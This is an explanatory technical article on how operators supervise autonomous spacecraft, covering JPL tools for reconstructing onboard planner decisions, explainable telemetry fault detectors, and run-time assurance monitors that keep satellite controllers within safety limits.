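| Plume detected, closer look taken, battery at 57% | The tasks match, but no run ended below 62% | The planner followed its goals, but something drew extra power or the battery is weak |
| No plume, no reset, battery at 72% | No run mapped 34 strips without a plume | The planner dropped six strips for a reason that the simulations did not include |

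With no plume and no reset, operators would check the planner's snapshot. Suppose it lists the memory as full. If telemetry shows that half the memory was free, the planner used a wrong value. If the memory really was full, dropping the strips was correct, and operators have to find out what filled it.

A rare outcome is not necessarily a fault. If the spacecraft maps 30 strips after finding a plume and having its camera reset, the flight matches only 1.5 per cent of the simulations. But every simulation that included both events also ended with 30 strips mapped, so the schedule is nominal. Someone still has to find out why the camera reset.

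Operators may also want to know why the spacecraft acted when it did. Suppose it detected the plume in minute 22 but began the closer look in minute 30. One of the JPL tools shows when each condition for a task was met. In this case it would show that the plume was in view from minute 22 to minute 50, the spectrometer was warm from minute 30, and there was free memory until minute 60. All three conditions held only between minutes 30 and 50, so the planner started the closer look as soon as it could. Operators can check each of these periods against telemetry.

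### Measuring how closely a simulation matches

An operator can find the right cluster by eye when there are only four. For thousands of runs with dozens of tasks, Bhamidipati and her co-authors developed a score based on dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that matches the same word spoken at different speeds. It lines up two flights even if everything in one happened a few minutes later.

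For tasks, the score depends on how far the periods in which they ran overlap. In simplified form, it is

score = shared time / combined time − gap / total span

Suppose the closer look ran from minute 30 to 42 in a simulation and from minute 33 to 45 in the real flight. The two periods overlap for 9 minutes and together cover 15, so the score is 9/15, or 0.6. If the real one had instead run from minute 60 to 72, an 18-minute gap would separate the periods, and the time from the earliest start to the latest end would be 42 minutes, so the score would be −18/42, or −0.43. Because the formula counts the gap, a task that just misses its simulated time scores higher than one that runs an hour late.

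The software separately scores how well each simulation matches on quantities such as battery charge and memory. To reduce false alarms, the software makes one list of the simulations that match best on tasks and another of those that match best on these quantities. It then calculates a weighted total only for simulations on both lists.

Bhamidipati and her co-authors tested the method on several simulated Triton flybys. They treated one simulation as the real flight, compared it with the others, and reported that the score distinguished expected from unexpected behaviour. Because the same simulator produced both the stand-in for the real flight and the predictions, the test shows that the score can compare two flights, but not how it performs when the simulator models the spacecraft incorrectly.

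### When the ground model is wrong

Bhamidipati and her co-authors acknowledge that they treat an unfamiliar flight as an anomaly only on the assumption that the simulations adequately represent what could happen. A healthy spacecraft will look faulty if the model leaves out a harmless possibility, and a real fault will look normal if the model's ranges are too wide.

An inaccurate model can still help operators notice a problem. Simulations that modeled DART's receiver as faultless would probably not have predicted the spacecraft's high fuel use. Operators would have known from the mismatch to look for a problem, but not whether it was in the spacecraft or the model.

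The greater danger is a mistake that the satellite and the ground share. JPL's engineers reused the onboard planner's model in their Kalman filter because building another would take more work. If this model assumes that the spectrometer uses 20 watts when it uses 30, then after 12 minutes the planner, the simulations and the filter's prediction are all wrong by 2 watt-hours. A battery measurement would correct the filter's estimate, but if the spacecraft doesn't measure a quantity, all three will give the same wrong value for it.

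Assumptions about the surroundings also matter, particularly when operators try to explain why a detector found nothing. In 2022, Castano and colleagues proposed comparing the possible explanations across many observations. In an invented example, a plume is visible in 30 per cent of observations. A healthy detector finds 90 per cent of plumes, one with a wrongly set threshold finds 20 per cent, and operators initially put the chance of a wrong threshold at 5 per cent.

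In any one observation, the healthy detector reports nothing with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the faulty one with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. After 15 independent observations without a detection, the probability of a wrong threshold is

(0.05 × 0.94¹⁵) / (0.05 × 0.94¹⁵ + 0.95 × 0.73¹⁵) ≈ 70 per cent.

If plumes are visible in only 5 per cent of observations, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent. Operators would suspect a detector that was working properly because they had overestimated how active Triton is. They would have far better statistics for clouds or ships seen from Earth orbit, so this kind of error should be smaller.

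Operators can check a model for errors by comparing its predictions with telemetry over several flights. If a battery's charge ends five points below the prediction once, the cause may be an unusual load, but if this happens every time, the model probably needs correcting, or the battery has aged. Every correction then has to reach all the models that describe the same equipment. Vaquero and colleagues gave one engineer, the modelling consistency lead, the job of approving each change and making sure that the owners of the other models follow it. In its 2023 findings, JPL wrote that "Modeling is hard" and warned that missions are reluctant to adopt tools that need new models.

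### The autonomy engineer

The JPL team also proposed a new job, the autonomy engineer, for someone who knows both conventional operations and the onboard planner. Before the flight, the engineer would oversee how everyone's goals are combined into one plan. Afterwards, the engineer would lead the reconstruction and explain the planner's behaviour to colleagues who are used to command sequences.

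Castano and colleagues wrote in 2023 that early user studies had shown the role to be a great help. This may be because most specialists don't need to understand the planner in detail. JPL found in 2023 that many checks of the spacecraft's equipment and scientific data can go on as before once somebody has rebuilt the executed plan, which supports this explanation.

The autonomy engineer's role also makes a team dependent on a few people. Keeping an autonomy engineer available to a satellite at all hours takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and each works about 40. A constellation could share these five if all its satellites use the same planner. But if the other specialists never practise reading the planner's decisions, they will struggle whenever the autonomy engineer is wrong or absent.

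### The first user study

In 2022, Castano and colleagues reported a three-day study with six participants. Four worked on JPL flight projects, as a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, a scientist and the autonomy engineer, came from the team that had designed the tools and already knew the scenario. The autonomy engineer's success is therefore weak evidence of how well a newcomer to the planner would do that job.

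The participants learned that earlier data had revealed an unexpected plume. The researchers guided them towards a plan in which the spacecraft would photograph the plume again only if its onboard detector confirmed that it still existed. In the scripted flight, the spacecraft found and photographed the plume. The camera then reset, and the spacecraft photographed only the lower-priority older target. The participants had to work out what had happened.

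A member of the research team operated the mock-ups at the participants' request. This encouraged participants to say aloud what they wanted to see and why, but it could not show whether they would get lost in a menu or open the wrong screen on their own. The researchers recorded the discussions, collected written answers each day and grouped the comments by theme.

The study found flaws in the design. At first, the tools displayed only a rough prediction, and the scientists debated which of three observations to give up. Detailed results from 10,000 simulations later showed a 2 per cent chance of completing all three. One scientist pointed out that on a real mission the team might have spent a month arguing "for nothing". Running 300 simulations early would have been enough to reveal this possibility, because the chance that an outcome with a probability of 2 per cent never appears in 300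 runs is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. Castano and colleagues planned to show better predictions earlier.

Probabilities also changed how the scientists negotiated. When one scientist made room for a new observation, the chance of completing their own observation fell from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent. The scientist felt that this compromised the observation, even though it would probably still happen, and the group looked for ways to relax the plan without relying on autonomy. Some participants found it arbitrary to base such decisions on models of poorly understood places.

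To reconstruct decisions, participants compared the telemetry with several clusters. One spacecraft engineer expected this to help when the planner's records had not yet arrived, because the clusters would suggest what the planner had probably chosen. Most participants relied more on the timeline than on the diagram of connected tasks. The scenario was simple, but the researchers expected realistic plans to produce 20 or more related clusters, which would be harder to search.

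Castano and colleagues concluded that participants generally completed their tasks, but did not report how long people took to connect the missing picture with the camera reset, how many wrong explanations they considered or whether their trust in the planner changed. The study can therefore show what operators wanted from the tools, but not how accurately they understood the spacecraft.

### The later design simulation

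JPL then ran a more demanding trial, a design simulation in which staff act out a future mission's operations. According to JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022), eight JPL scientists and operators analysed two simulated Triton flybys in two full sessions. The planner produced unintuitive schedules because of competing goals and conflicting instruments, and the participants had to investigate several onboard anomalies. The researchers tested separate displays for the engineers responsible for autonomy, data management, power and instruments.

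JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022) covers planning. Participants set goals and received results in two cycles, with observations of plumes, storms, gravity and magnetic fields. A second cycle makes a trial more realistic because operators have to plan from their own interpretation of the first flight, and any mistakes in it can carry over into the next set of goals.

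In their 2023 findings from the trial, JPL's engineers noted that people in different roles need different explanations. A scientist may want to know why the spacecraft skipped a target, while a power engineer asks why the battery is low, even if both have the same cause. The JPL engineers also noticed that operators instinctively compare predictions with telemetry, which only helps if the tools lead them to the relevant predictions.

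Castano and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the simulation had "largely validated" the tools. They wrote that operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions confidently. For details, they referred readers to *Workflows, user interfaces, and algorithms for operations of autonomous spacecraft* (Rossi, Stegun Vaquero and colleagues, 2023). But operators' confidence doesn't show that their interpretations were accurate. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers, including the wrong ones.

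JPL also reported in its 2022 summaries that the tools helped participants gain trust in the planner. Greater trust is a good result only if the planner was trustworthy. A test of supervision would also include a flight in which the planner made a bad decision and count how many participants noticed.

None of these JPL summaries mentions a comparison group or gives the number of anomalies that participants explained correctly. Experienced operators might have explained most of them with ordinary telemetry displays, so measuring how much the new tools added would require a comparison group working without them. There were also few cases. Even if participants had explained five anomalies out of five, their true error rate could have been as high as 45 per cent, since people with that error rate would still get all five right about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

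An actual mission would add difficulties that the mock-ups leave out. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the tools, so the simulations probably always included something close to the "real" flight. On a mission, the battery ages, telemetry goes missing, and an anomaly may occur that nobody thought to simulate.

Still, the participants were professionals in roles close to their own jobs, which is rare in research on supervising automation. Testing mock-ups is also a sensible way to find out what a tool should display before anyone writes the software. The two trials provide much better evidence for the design of the tools than for any claim about how many faults operators would find using them.

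### Tools on working missions

JPL based part of its method on software for the Perseverance Mars rover. Vaquero and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the rover's team used automated scheduling on the ground every day and expected to move it on board soon. The team uses Cocpit to plan activities, Copilot to predict how the schedule changes when activities run longer or shorter than expected, and Crosscheck to help understand why the scheduler produced a particular schedule. The Neptune project extended Copilot's approach to faults and to chance events such as plumes.

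Perseverance's operators also have a tool called Caspian for examining how the rover steers itself. According to Castano and colleagues (2023), it displays the paths the rover computed, the terrain's height and the places the rover marked as dangerous. An operator can see, for example, that the rover went left because it had marked the ground to the right as unsafe, and can check that marking against the terrain map.

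These tools are better evidence of practical value than mock-ups, because a working team chose to build and use them, but they don't directly show how well the same approach would work for a satellite. When a scheduler runs on the ground, Crosscheck's users have all its inputs and can correct the schedule before it is carried out. When the scheduler runs on board, they have only the inputs the spacecraft sends back, and by then the activity is over.

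Ground-based planning software has provided explanations on other missions too. ESA's comet orbiter Rosetta used a scheduler called ASPEN-RSS, which showed users which constraints were keeping an observation out of the schedule. For an Earth satellite, the same feature could show an operator that an image of the coast is missing because of a battery constraint rather than a memory constraint.

In 2023, JPL planned to use its new reconstruction tools in three projects the following year: the lunar rovers of CADRE, a field campaign with the robot EELS and a testbed called MASCOT. CADRE's planning team had already adopted the tool for writing task networks. JPL reported that it drastically reduced modelling time and let people without planning expertise contribute, but gave no figures. This puts the method's first step to real use but doesn't test whether operators can explain afterwards what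 a planner did.

Milano, in *Advanced Multi-Mission Operations Systems*, describes a separate four-month study of the ground software that NASA missions share. The study used more than 30 interviews covering at least ten missions, some outside JPL, to find out what the software lacks for checking an autonomous spacecraft's work. The account is an undated page in a designer's portfolio, so it is weak evidence of results.

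Earth satellites would be good for testing the complete cycle. Their operators can often get more telemetry than a Neptune mission could send, and can repeat the comparison every day instead of once per flyby. They could also start with a satellite that follows an ordinary command sequence. Because they would know exactly what it was supposed to do, they could measure how often the tools reconstruct its activities correctly before relying on them for an onboard planner.

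## Laboratory tests of fault detectors that explain their alarms

The JPL tools help operators reconstruct what a planner did, but a planner can respond to a fault only if something on board has detected it. Most satellites detect faults with fixed rules. Researchers are also testing neural networks that could detect faults no rule describes, and some of their methods add an explanation to each alarm. Most of these tests use recorded or simulated telemetry with artificial faults, and don't involve the operators who would read the explanations.

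### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns a stretch of telemetry into a set of inner values, and its decoder rebuilds the telemetry from those values. Engineers train the network on normal data only, so it rebuilds normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt telemetry, exceeds a threshold.

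An invented example has two channels, the speed of a reaction wheel and the current in its motor, both scaled from 0 to 1. In normal operation they rise and fall together. The network reduces the two readings to one inner value, their average, and outputs it for both channels.

| Situation | Speed | Current | Both rebuilt as | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, slow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
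| Normal, fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Friction in the bearing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Current sensor reads low | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Both faults raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.001. A fixed limit of 0.8 on each channel would miss them because only the combination of values is unusual.

The alarm is the same in both cases, but operators should respond differently. They might rest a wheel with a worn bearing but keep using one with a bad sensor. Looking at the channels separately helps only a little, since each is wrong by 0.1 in both cases. The errors have opposite signs, but somebody has to know what each pattern means. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) similarly argues that technicians who look after thousands of devices can learn little from a bare score about the cause or the best remedy. A bare score would also fall short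 of the European standard, which requires an anomaly report to identify the anomaly.

### The peephole method

*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to label an autoencoder's alarms. The team comes from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA. Their method reads one layer inside the network and produces a short list of probabilities, which they call a peephole.

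1. **Compress.** The layer multiplies its inputs *x* by a matrix of weights *A*. A singular value decomposition, *A* = *PΣQ*ᵀ, finds the directions in the input to which the layer responds most strongly. The software keeps the strongest 50 and calculates how far the current input lies along each of them, *v* = *Q′*ᵀ*x*.
2. **Assign to clusters.** A Gaussian mixture describes the usual positions of *v* as 50 overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. For a new *v*, it gives the probability *dⱼ* that the point belongs to cluster *j*.
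3. **Translate into labels.** Engineers take examples with known labels and count what share of each cluster carries each label. These shares form a matrix *U*, and the peephole is *p* = *Ud*.

This example of the steps uses two clusters and two labels, "offset" and "noise". Suppose a layer has two inputs and computes 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. It responds most strongly to the sum of its inputs, so compressing the input to one number gives *v* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2. For the input (1, 1), *v* is 1.41.

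The clusters have their centres at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and are equally common. The new point's relative likelihoods are

exp(−1.41²/2) ≈ 0.368 for cluster 1 and exp(−2.59²/2) ≈ 0.035 for cluster 2,

which makes *d* = (0.91, 0.09). Of the labelled examples in cluster 1, 80 per cent were offsets and 20 per cent noise. In cluster 2, 30 per cent were offsets and 70 per cent noise. The probabilities of the two labels are therefore

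offset: 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.09 ≈ 0.76
noise: 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.09 ≈ 0.24.

Operators would read "probably an offset". Engineers can inspect every number in the last two steps, so the team preferred this calculation to a second neural network for classifying the alarms.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. First, the input (2, 0) gives the same *v* as (1, 1), so both get the same labels. Second, the probabilities always add up to 1, even for a fault that resembles none of the examples. A point at *v* = 20 is far from both clusters but closer to cluster 2, so the method labels it noise with a probability of 70 per cent.

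The software could warn operators about such a point by also reporting how unlikely it is under the whole mixture. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian mixture this way on ESA's small satellite Φsat-2, to measure how far a patch of sea in an image lies from normal sea.

### The test on four reaction wheels

Capelli and colleagues tested peepholes on telemetry from an ESA Earth-observation mission. The network examined 16 consecutive samples at a time from four channels on each of the satellite's four reaction wheels, so each window held 256 values. The team trained the network, which has about two million parameters, on about 850,000 normal windows. Its inner layer also holds 256 values, so the layer's size doesn't force the network to discard anything, and only a test can show whether it rebuilds faults badly.

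Real faults are rare, so the team made artificial ones by adding random noise, a constant offset, a single spike or a step lasting half the window to the signal, or by altering its frequency content. The fault affected all 16 channels in some tests and only one wheel's channels in others.

The team measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a faulty window gets a higher score than a normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The autoencoder's AUC was between 0.97 and 1, and was lowest for a fault in a single wheel. However, the added disturbance carried as much energy as the normal signal, which Capelli and colleagues call challenging. A slowly wearing bearing would begin with a much smaller disturbance.

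A detector with a high AUC can still raise frequent false alarms. The team set the threshold so that fewer than one normal window in 1,000 would trigger an alarm. A satellite that checked a new window every 10 seconds would check 8,640 a day and could raise eight false alarms.

The labels separated many fault types when all channels were affected, although the method partly confused altered frequency content with noise and steps. When only one wheel was affected, the labels separated faults less clearly, and offsets overlapped with steps. A step that began before the window looks like an offset within it, which may explain the overlap.

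The test data also contained one real anomaly that experts had identified. The peepholes labelled it as an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the label describes the signal's shape, not its cause. A higher motor current could come from friction, a drifting sensor or a planner that has commanded a faster turn.

### The bias towards the first wheel

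The team also used the four wheels as labels to test whether peepholes could locate a fault. The peepholes identified the faulty wheel for noise and spikes, but for the other three fault types they tended to indicate the first wheel, whichever wheel had the fault.

Finding this problem before launch is a success for the method, since the near-perfect AUC did not reveal it. Engineers who know about it can examine the training data, retrain the network or tell operators not to rely on the wheel labels.

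If nobody had noticed, the labels could have sent operators to the wrong wheel. Suppose the method names the first wheel for 90 per cent of its own faults and for 60 per cent of faults in each of the others, and all four wheels fail equally often. When the label says "first wheel", the probability that it is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 33 per cent.

A satellite typically needs three wheels to turn about every axis, so a set of four has one spare. An operator who switches off a healthy first wheel is left with two healthy wheels and the faulty one. Software that acted on the label automatically could make the same mistake between passes, unless a separate monitor blocked it.

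Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder, but the peephole calculation could also contribute. Compression can discard the difference between two wheels, as it discarded the difference between (1, 1) and (2, 0). Counting can also favour one label, because the team analysed only windows that had raised an alarm. Suppose the detector flags 900 faults in the first wheel and 600 in each of the other three, and all of them fall into one cluster. *U* then gives the first wheel 900/2,700, or 33 per cent, and each other wheel 22 per cent. An operator who reads only the most probable label would see "first wheel" every time. Engineers could test this explanation by using equal numbers of flagged examples from each wheel and checking whether the bias disappears.

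### Real anomalies are harder to detect

Detectors do much worse on real anomalies than on these artificial faults. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents telemetry from ESA missions in which operations engineers marked the unusual events. The telemetry from the benchmark's two missions contains 148 anomalies and 690 "rare nominal events", such as commanded manoeuvres and resets.

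Kotowski and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, related to the one Capelli and colleagues used. On a small set of channels from the first mission, with the stricter of two thresholds, it found 34 per cent of the marked events, and only about 6 per cent of its detections were correct. These figures are not directly comparable with AUC. Kotowski and colleagues attribute the false detections to noise and varying sampling rates, and expect that better processing of the scores could remove many of them.

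Newer networks do better. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues trained several on the same data, using the marked events as examples. On the first mission's full set of channels, the best network found 63 per cent of events, and 83 per cent of its detections were correct. These figures need some caution, because the paper lists this network's accuracy as 98 per cent, but the paper's own formula gives 56 per cent.

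The benchmark also scores whether a detector identifies the affected channels, which Kotowski and colleagues consider crucial for operators. One program, which forecasts each channel and looks for deviations, scored 0.84 out of 1 on this, but only 15 per cent of its detections were correct. After an extra step that discards weaker detections, almost all the remaining ones were correct, but the channel score fell to 0.36. Operators would get fewer false alarms but less help in locating the fault.

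Rare nominal events are especially a problem for satellites with an onboard planner. A reset is an anomaly only if nobody ordered it, so the detector cannot classify it from the shape of the telemetry alone. A planner also produces many new schedules, which a detector trained on a fixed routine may flag as anomalies. The detector would need the planner's orders as input.

### Feature attribution

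Another way to explain an alarm is feature attribution, which divides a detector's score among its inputs. The widely used method SHAP measures how much the score changes when an input's typical value is replaced by its actual one, averaged over the orders in which this can happen. Suppose the score is 0.1 with typical values for both current and temperature, 0.5 with only the actual current, 0.2 with only the actual temperature and 0.9 with both. The contributions are

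current: ((0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.55
temperature: ((0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)) / 2 = 0.25.

They add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise in the score. Unlike a peephole, the method needs no labelled faults. However, it identifies only measurements, so operators have to work out the fault themselves.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) applied SHAP to the inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs least accurately. *Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations* (2024) used SHAP to examine a temperature anomaly in June 2024 on Euclid, an ESA space telescope. It lists as the main contributors one channel's value a day earlier and another's values 10 and 30 minutes earlier. These results suggest where engineers could look for a cause, but an input can help predict a temperature without having caused it to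 change.

Cuéllar, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry*, built a detector around the size, frequency and shape of known anomalies in two NASA datasets. It found every anomaly in the test data, and 95.3 per cent of its detections were correct. They then analysed particular cases to show what the detector had relied on when it flagged them. The high detection scores do not establish that these explanations identify the fault.

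In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, weakened one component at a time, and checked whether SHAP and a similar method, LIME, pointed to the right measurements. Their detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the results may not carry over to autoencoders.

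| Scenario | LIME: a correct measurement ranked first | SHAP: a correct measurement ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Turning in place | 45% | 41% |
| Approaching another craft, same start each time | 36% | 49% |
| Approaching another craft, random starts | 27% | 32% |

Operators who looked at the top three measurements would do better. In the scenario with random starts, SHAP's top three included a correct measurement 64 per cent of the time. Explanations were worse when the detector performed badly and for subtle faults, which are the ones operators most need help with.

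The task was easier than it would be in orbit for two reasons. In each run, the training faults affected the same axis and type of component as the test fault. Narayan and Martin also explained only correct alarms, so the results do not show what operators would read after a false alarm.

Φsat-2 offers a related example, although it analyses images and not telemetry. Szywala and colleagues trained their software on simulated images and then ran it on real ones. It flagged large areas of normal sea and labelled most of them as sediment. The software was working as designed, and its output in the mission environment matched the reference output from the ground almost exactly. But the real images had a different brightness scale and came from a different camera than the training data. They then retrained the software on real images.

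### What an explanation costs on board

Capelli and colleagues say that peepholes need only slightly more computing, but they give no measurement on flight hardware. A rough count supports their claim. If the network's two largest layers hold about a million weights each, compressing the input to 50 numbers takes about 200,000 multiplications, and comparing those numbers with 50 clusters takes another 125,000. The autoencoder needs at least two million for each window, and the peephole calculation runs only after an alarm. The singular value decomposition can be done once, on the ground.

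The extra memory is more significant. The same 325,000 numbers take 1.3 megabytes at four bytes each, on top of about 8 megabytes for the autoencoder. Together they would take more than half of the 16 megabytes of working memory in the typical small satellite computer described in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026).

Measurements from Φsat-2's software also suggest that the clustering takes little computing time. On hardware like the satellite's, the neural encoder took about 17 milliseconds per image patch, and the Gaussian mixture took 0.029 milliseconds. The mixture for peepholes is larger, but even if it took 100 times as long, it would take only about 3 milliseconds.

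The detector therefore uses most of the computing resources, and engineers can shrink it. Goetze and colleagues reduced a forecasting network from 317,000 parameters to 29,000 and its working memory to 59 kilobytes, according to a software profiler. Almost all of its detections were still correct, but the share of events it found fell from 72 to 62 per cent.

A detector without a neural network can be smaller still. Phillips built one for the planned small satellite Delfi Twin (*Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection*, 2026). The detector predicts each temperature and tracks how far the measurement departs from the prediction. On a microcontroller, it needed about 0.6 milliseconds per sample and 3.4 kilobytes of working memory. Its alerts give the sensor, the time, the direction and size of the deviation, and the evidence that triggered them. Producing this explanation takes almost no extra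 computation because it consists of numbers the detector has already calculated.

### Faithful, true and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states why the detector raised the alarm, true if it describes what is wrong with the satellite, and useful if it helps operators decide better or faster. Suppose the third wheel fails, and a biased autoencoder raises the alarm because it reconstructs the first wheel's channels badly. The explanation "first wheel" would be faithful but false. It would help an engineer debug the detector but mislead an operator who has to choose a wheel.

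| Method | Faithful to the detector | True of the satellite | Useful to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peepholes | Not tested separately | Tested with artificial faults and the shape of one real anomaly | Not tested |
| SHAP and LIME | Indirect evidence | Tested in simulation, with mixed results | Not tested |
| Alerts from temperature predictions | Follows from the design | Detection tested with artificial faults; no diagnosis attempted | Not tested |

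Peepholes may not show what triggered an alarm, because they describe a layer in the encoder, while the alarm depends on the error in the decoder's reconstruction of the telemetry. Engineers could test an explanation that names a wheel by replacing that wheel's four channels with normal data and running the detector again. If the alarm persists, something other than that wheel's data triggered it.

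Phillips calls his alerts "detector-faithful rather than diagnostic" and leaves diagnosis to operators on the ground. This aim is modest, but it avoids confidently telling them the wrong cause. The alerts still depend on accurate predictions. In his tests, a small but lasting error in the predicted temperature caused persistent false alerts. Letting the detector correct its own predictions removed most of these, but such corrections can also mask a real fault, much as a planner can hide a weakening battery.

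Operators can catch a wrong label if they also receive the data behind it. They could see, for example, that the third wheel's current had jumped while the label named the first. A window of 256 16-bit values is about 4 kilobits, which even a link of 100 kilobits a second can carry in about 0.04 seconds.

It is uncertain whether operators would check an alarm's label against the telemetry, since people in other experiments accepted wrong answers more readily when those answers came with an explanation. A trial using recorded telemetry could include some labels that name the wrong wheel and compare how often operators with and without labels switch off a healthy wheel.

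## Tests of safety limits and staged transfer of authority

A satellite that acts on a wrong diagnosis could switch off a working reaction wheel before anyone on the ground sees the alarm. Engineers can limit such damage even if they do not fully understand the software's decisions. With run-time assurance, a separate monitor checks proposed actions and replaces any that would break a safety limit. With a staged transfer of authority, operators let the software act only after they have seen it make similar decisions, and they start with actions that can do little harm.

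### How run-time assurance works

The monitor works with any controller, because it checks the proposed action and not how the controller arrived at it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test in which a person with a joystick acted as the controller, and the monitor kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. The paper summarises STARS, a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The programme developed neural controllers for satellites that inspect other spacecraft, safety limits for those controllers and an interface for the people supervising them.

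Engineers first define a safe set. For each limit *i*, they write a function *hᵢ*(*x*) that gives the remaining margin when the satellite is in state *x*, which includes its position, speed and battery charge. The safe set *C* contains every state in which no margin is negative.

In the switching form of run-time assurance, the satellite carries out the proposed action if that keeps it in the safe set, and a backup action if not:

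*u* = *u*(proposed) if *φ*(*x*) is in *C*
*u* = *u*(backup) otherwise

Here *u* is the action the satellite carries out, and *φ*(*x*) is the state the monitor predicts if the satellite follows the proposal. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe mode as a rudimentary version of run-time assurance. Their own backups are meant to keep the satellite working on its mission.

The barrier-function form changes the proposal as little as possible:

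minimise ‖*u* − *u*(proposed)‖² subject to *ḣᵢ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*hᵢ*(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every limit *i*

The first expression is the squared difference between the actual and the proposed action. *ḣᵢ* is the rate at which margin *i* changes if the satellite carries out *u*. The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. The satellite may therefore use up a large margin quickly, but it must not reduce the margin at all once it reaches the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, notes that this form intervenes more smoothly than switching straight to a backup.

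### A braking example

Suppose a satellite is 50 metres from a target and can brake at no more than 0.01 metres per second squared. At a distance *d*, with maximum braking *a*, the highest closing speed from which it can still stop is

√(2*ad*) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 metre per second.

The margin is this speed minus the actual closing speed *v*, so *h* = √(2*ad*) − *v*. Requiring only that the distance stay above zero would not be enough, because a satellite closing at 5 metres per second from 50 metres away would meet that limit but need 1,250 metres to stop.

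Let *u* be the acceleration towards the target, with negative values for braking, and let *α*(*h*) = 0.02*h*. The permitted speed falls as the satellite gets closer, at a rate of 0.01*v* when it is 50 metres away. The margin therefore changes at the rate *ḣ* = −0.01*v* − *u*, and the barrier condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.02 − 0.03*v*.

The table shows what happens if the controller proposes to accelerate at 0.005 metres per second squared and the monitor checks the action once a second.

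| Closing speed at 50 m | Margin | Switching form | Barrier-function form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s | Accepts the proposal | Accepts the proposal |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | Accepts the proposal | Brakes at 0.004 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | Brakes at 0.01 m/s² | Brakes at 0.01 m/s² |

At 0.8 metres per second, the switching form lets the satellite speed up because it would still be safe a second later. The barrier-function form is already braking gently. An operator would easily spot a sudden switch to full braking in the telemetry, but could mistake gentle braking for the controller's own command unless the satellite recorded the intervention.

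### Results from STARS and later simulations

The STARS researchers had good reason to keep safety separate from the neural controller. In one of their studies, three simulated satellites learned to travel between 20 inspection points. When two points were less than 250 metres apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross, a collision was practically certain. In another, Stanford researchers proved mathematically that a neural controller would always dock without crashing, but only for a simple two-dimensional task. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet work for systems with many inputs.

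The programme paper lists 11 limits, although its introduction gives the number as 14. They include a safe distance, a minimum battery charge and a maximum on total fuel use. The team enforced most of them with barrier functions and used switching for those that do not fit that form, such as the fuel limit.

In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed results for the attitude limits. They simulated a small satellite with three reaction wheels. It had to keep a sensor at least 40 degrees from the Sun, its battery above 1 kilojoule, one side below 10 °C, and its rotation and wheel speeds within limits. They ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, starting from random states inside the safe set.

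The satellite stayed within the limits in 98.32 per cent of the runs. It broke at least one limit in the other 84 runs, and more than one in 49 of those. The sensor came too close to the Sun in 43 runs, and the battery fell below its minimum in 32. Failures were more common when two of the wheels started close to their maximum speed.

The 5,000 runs had no controller, so they show little about how well the filter would restrain a bad one. The filter only had to deal with the satellite's initial rotation, its power use and the changing direction of the Sun. The simulation also had exact sensors and no disturbances, and the Earth never blocked the sunlight. A real satellite in low orbit usually spends part of each orbit in shadow, so keeping the battery charged would be harder.

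McQuinn and colleagues showed one run with a deliberately aggressive controller. Without the filter, the satellite was turning too fast within seconds, and its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds and never recovered. With the filter, the satellite stayed within every limit except the one for pointing its antenna at the ground, which it violated slightly.

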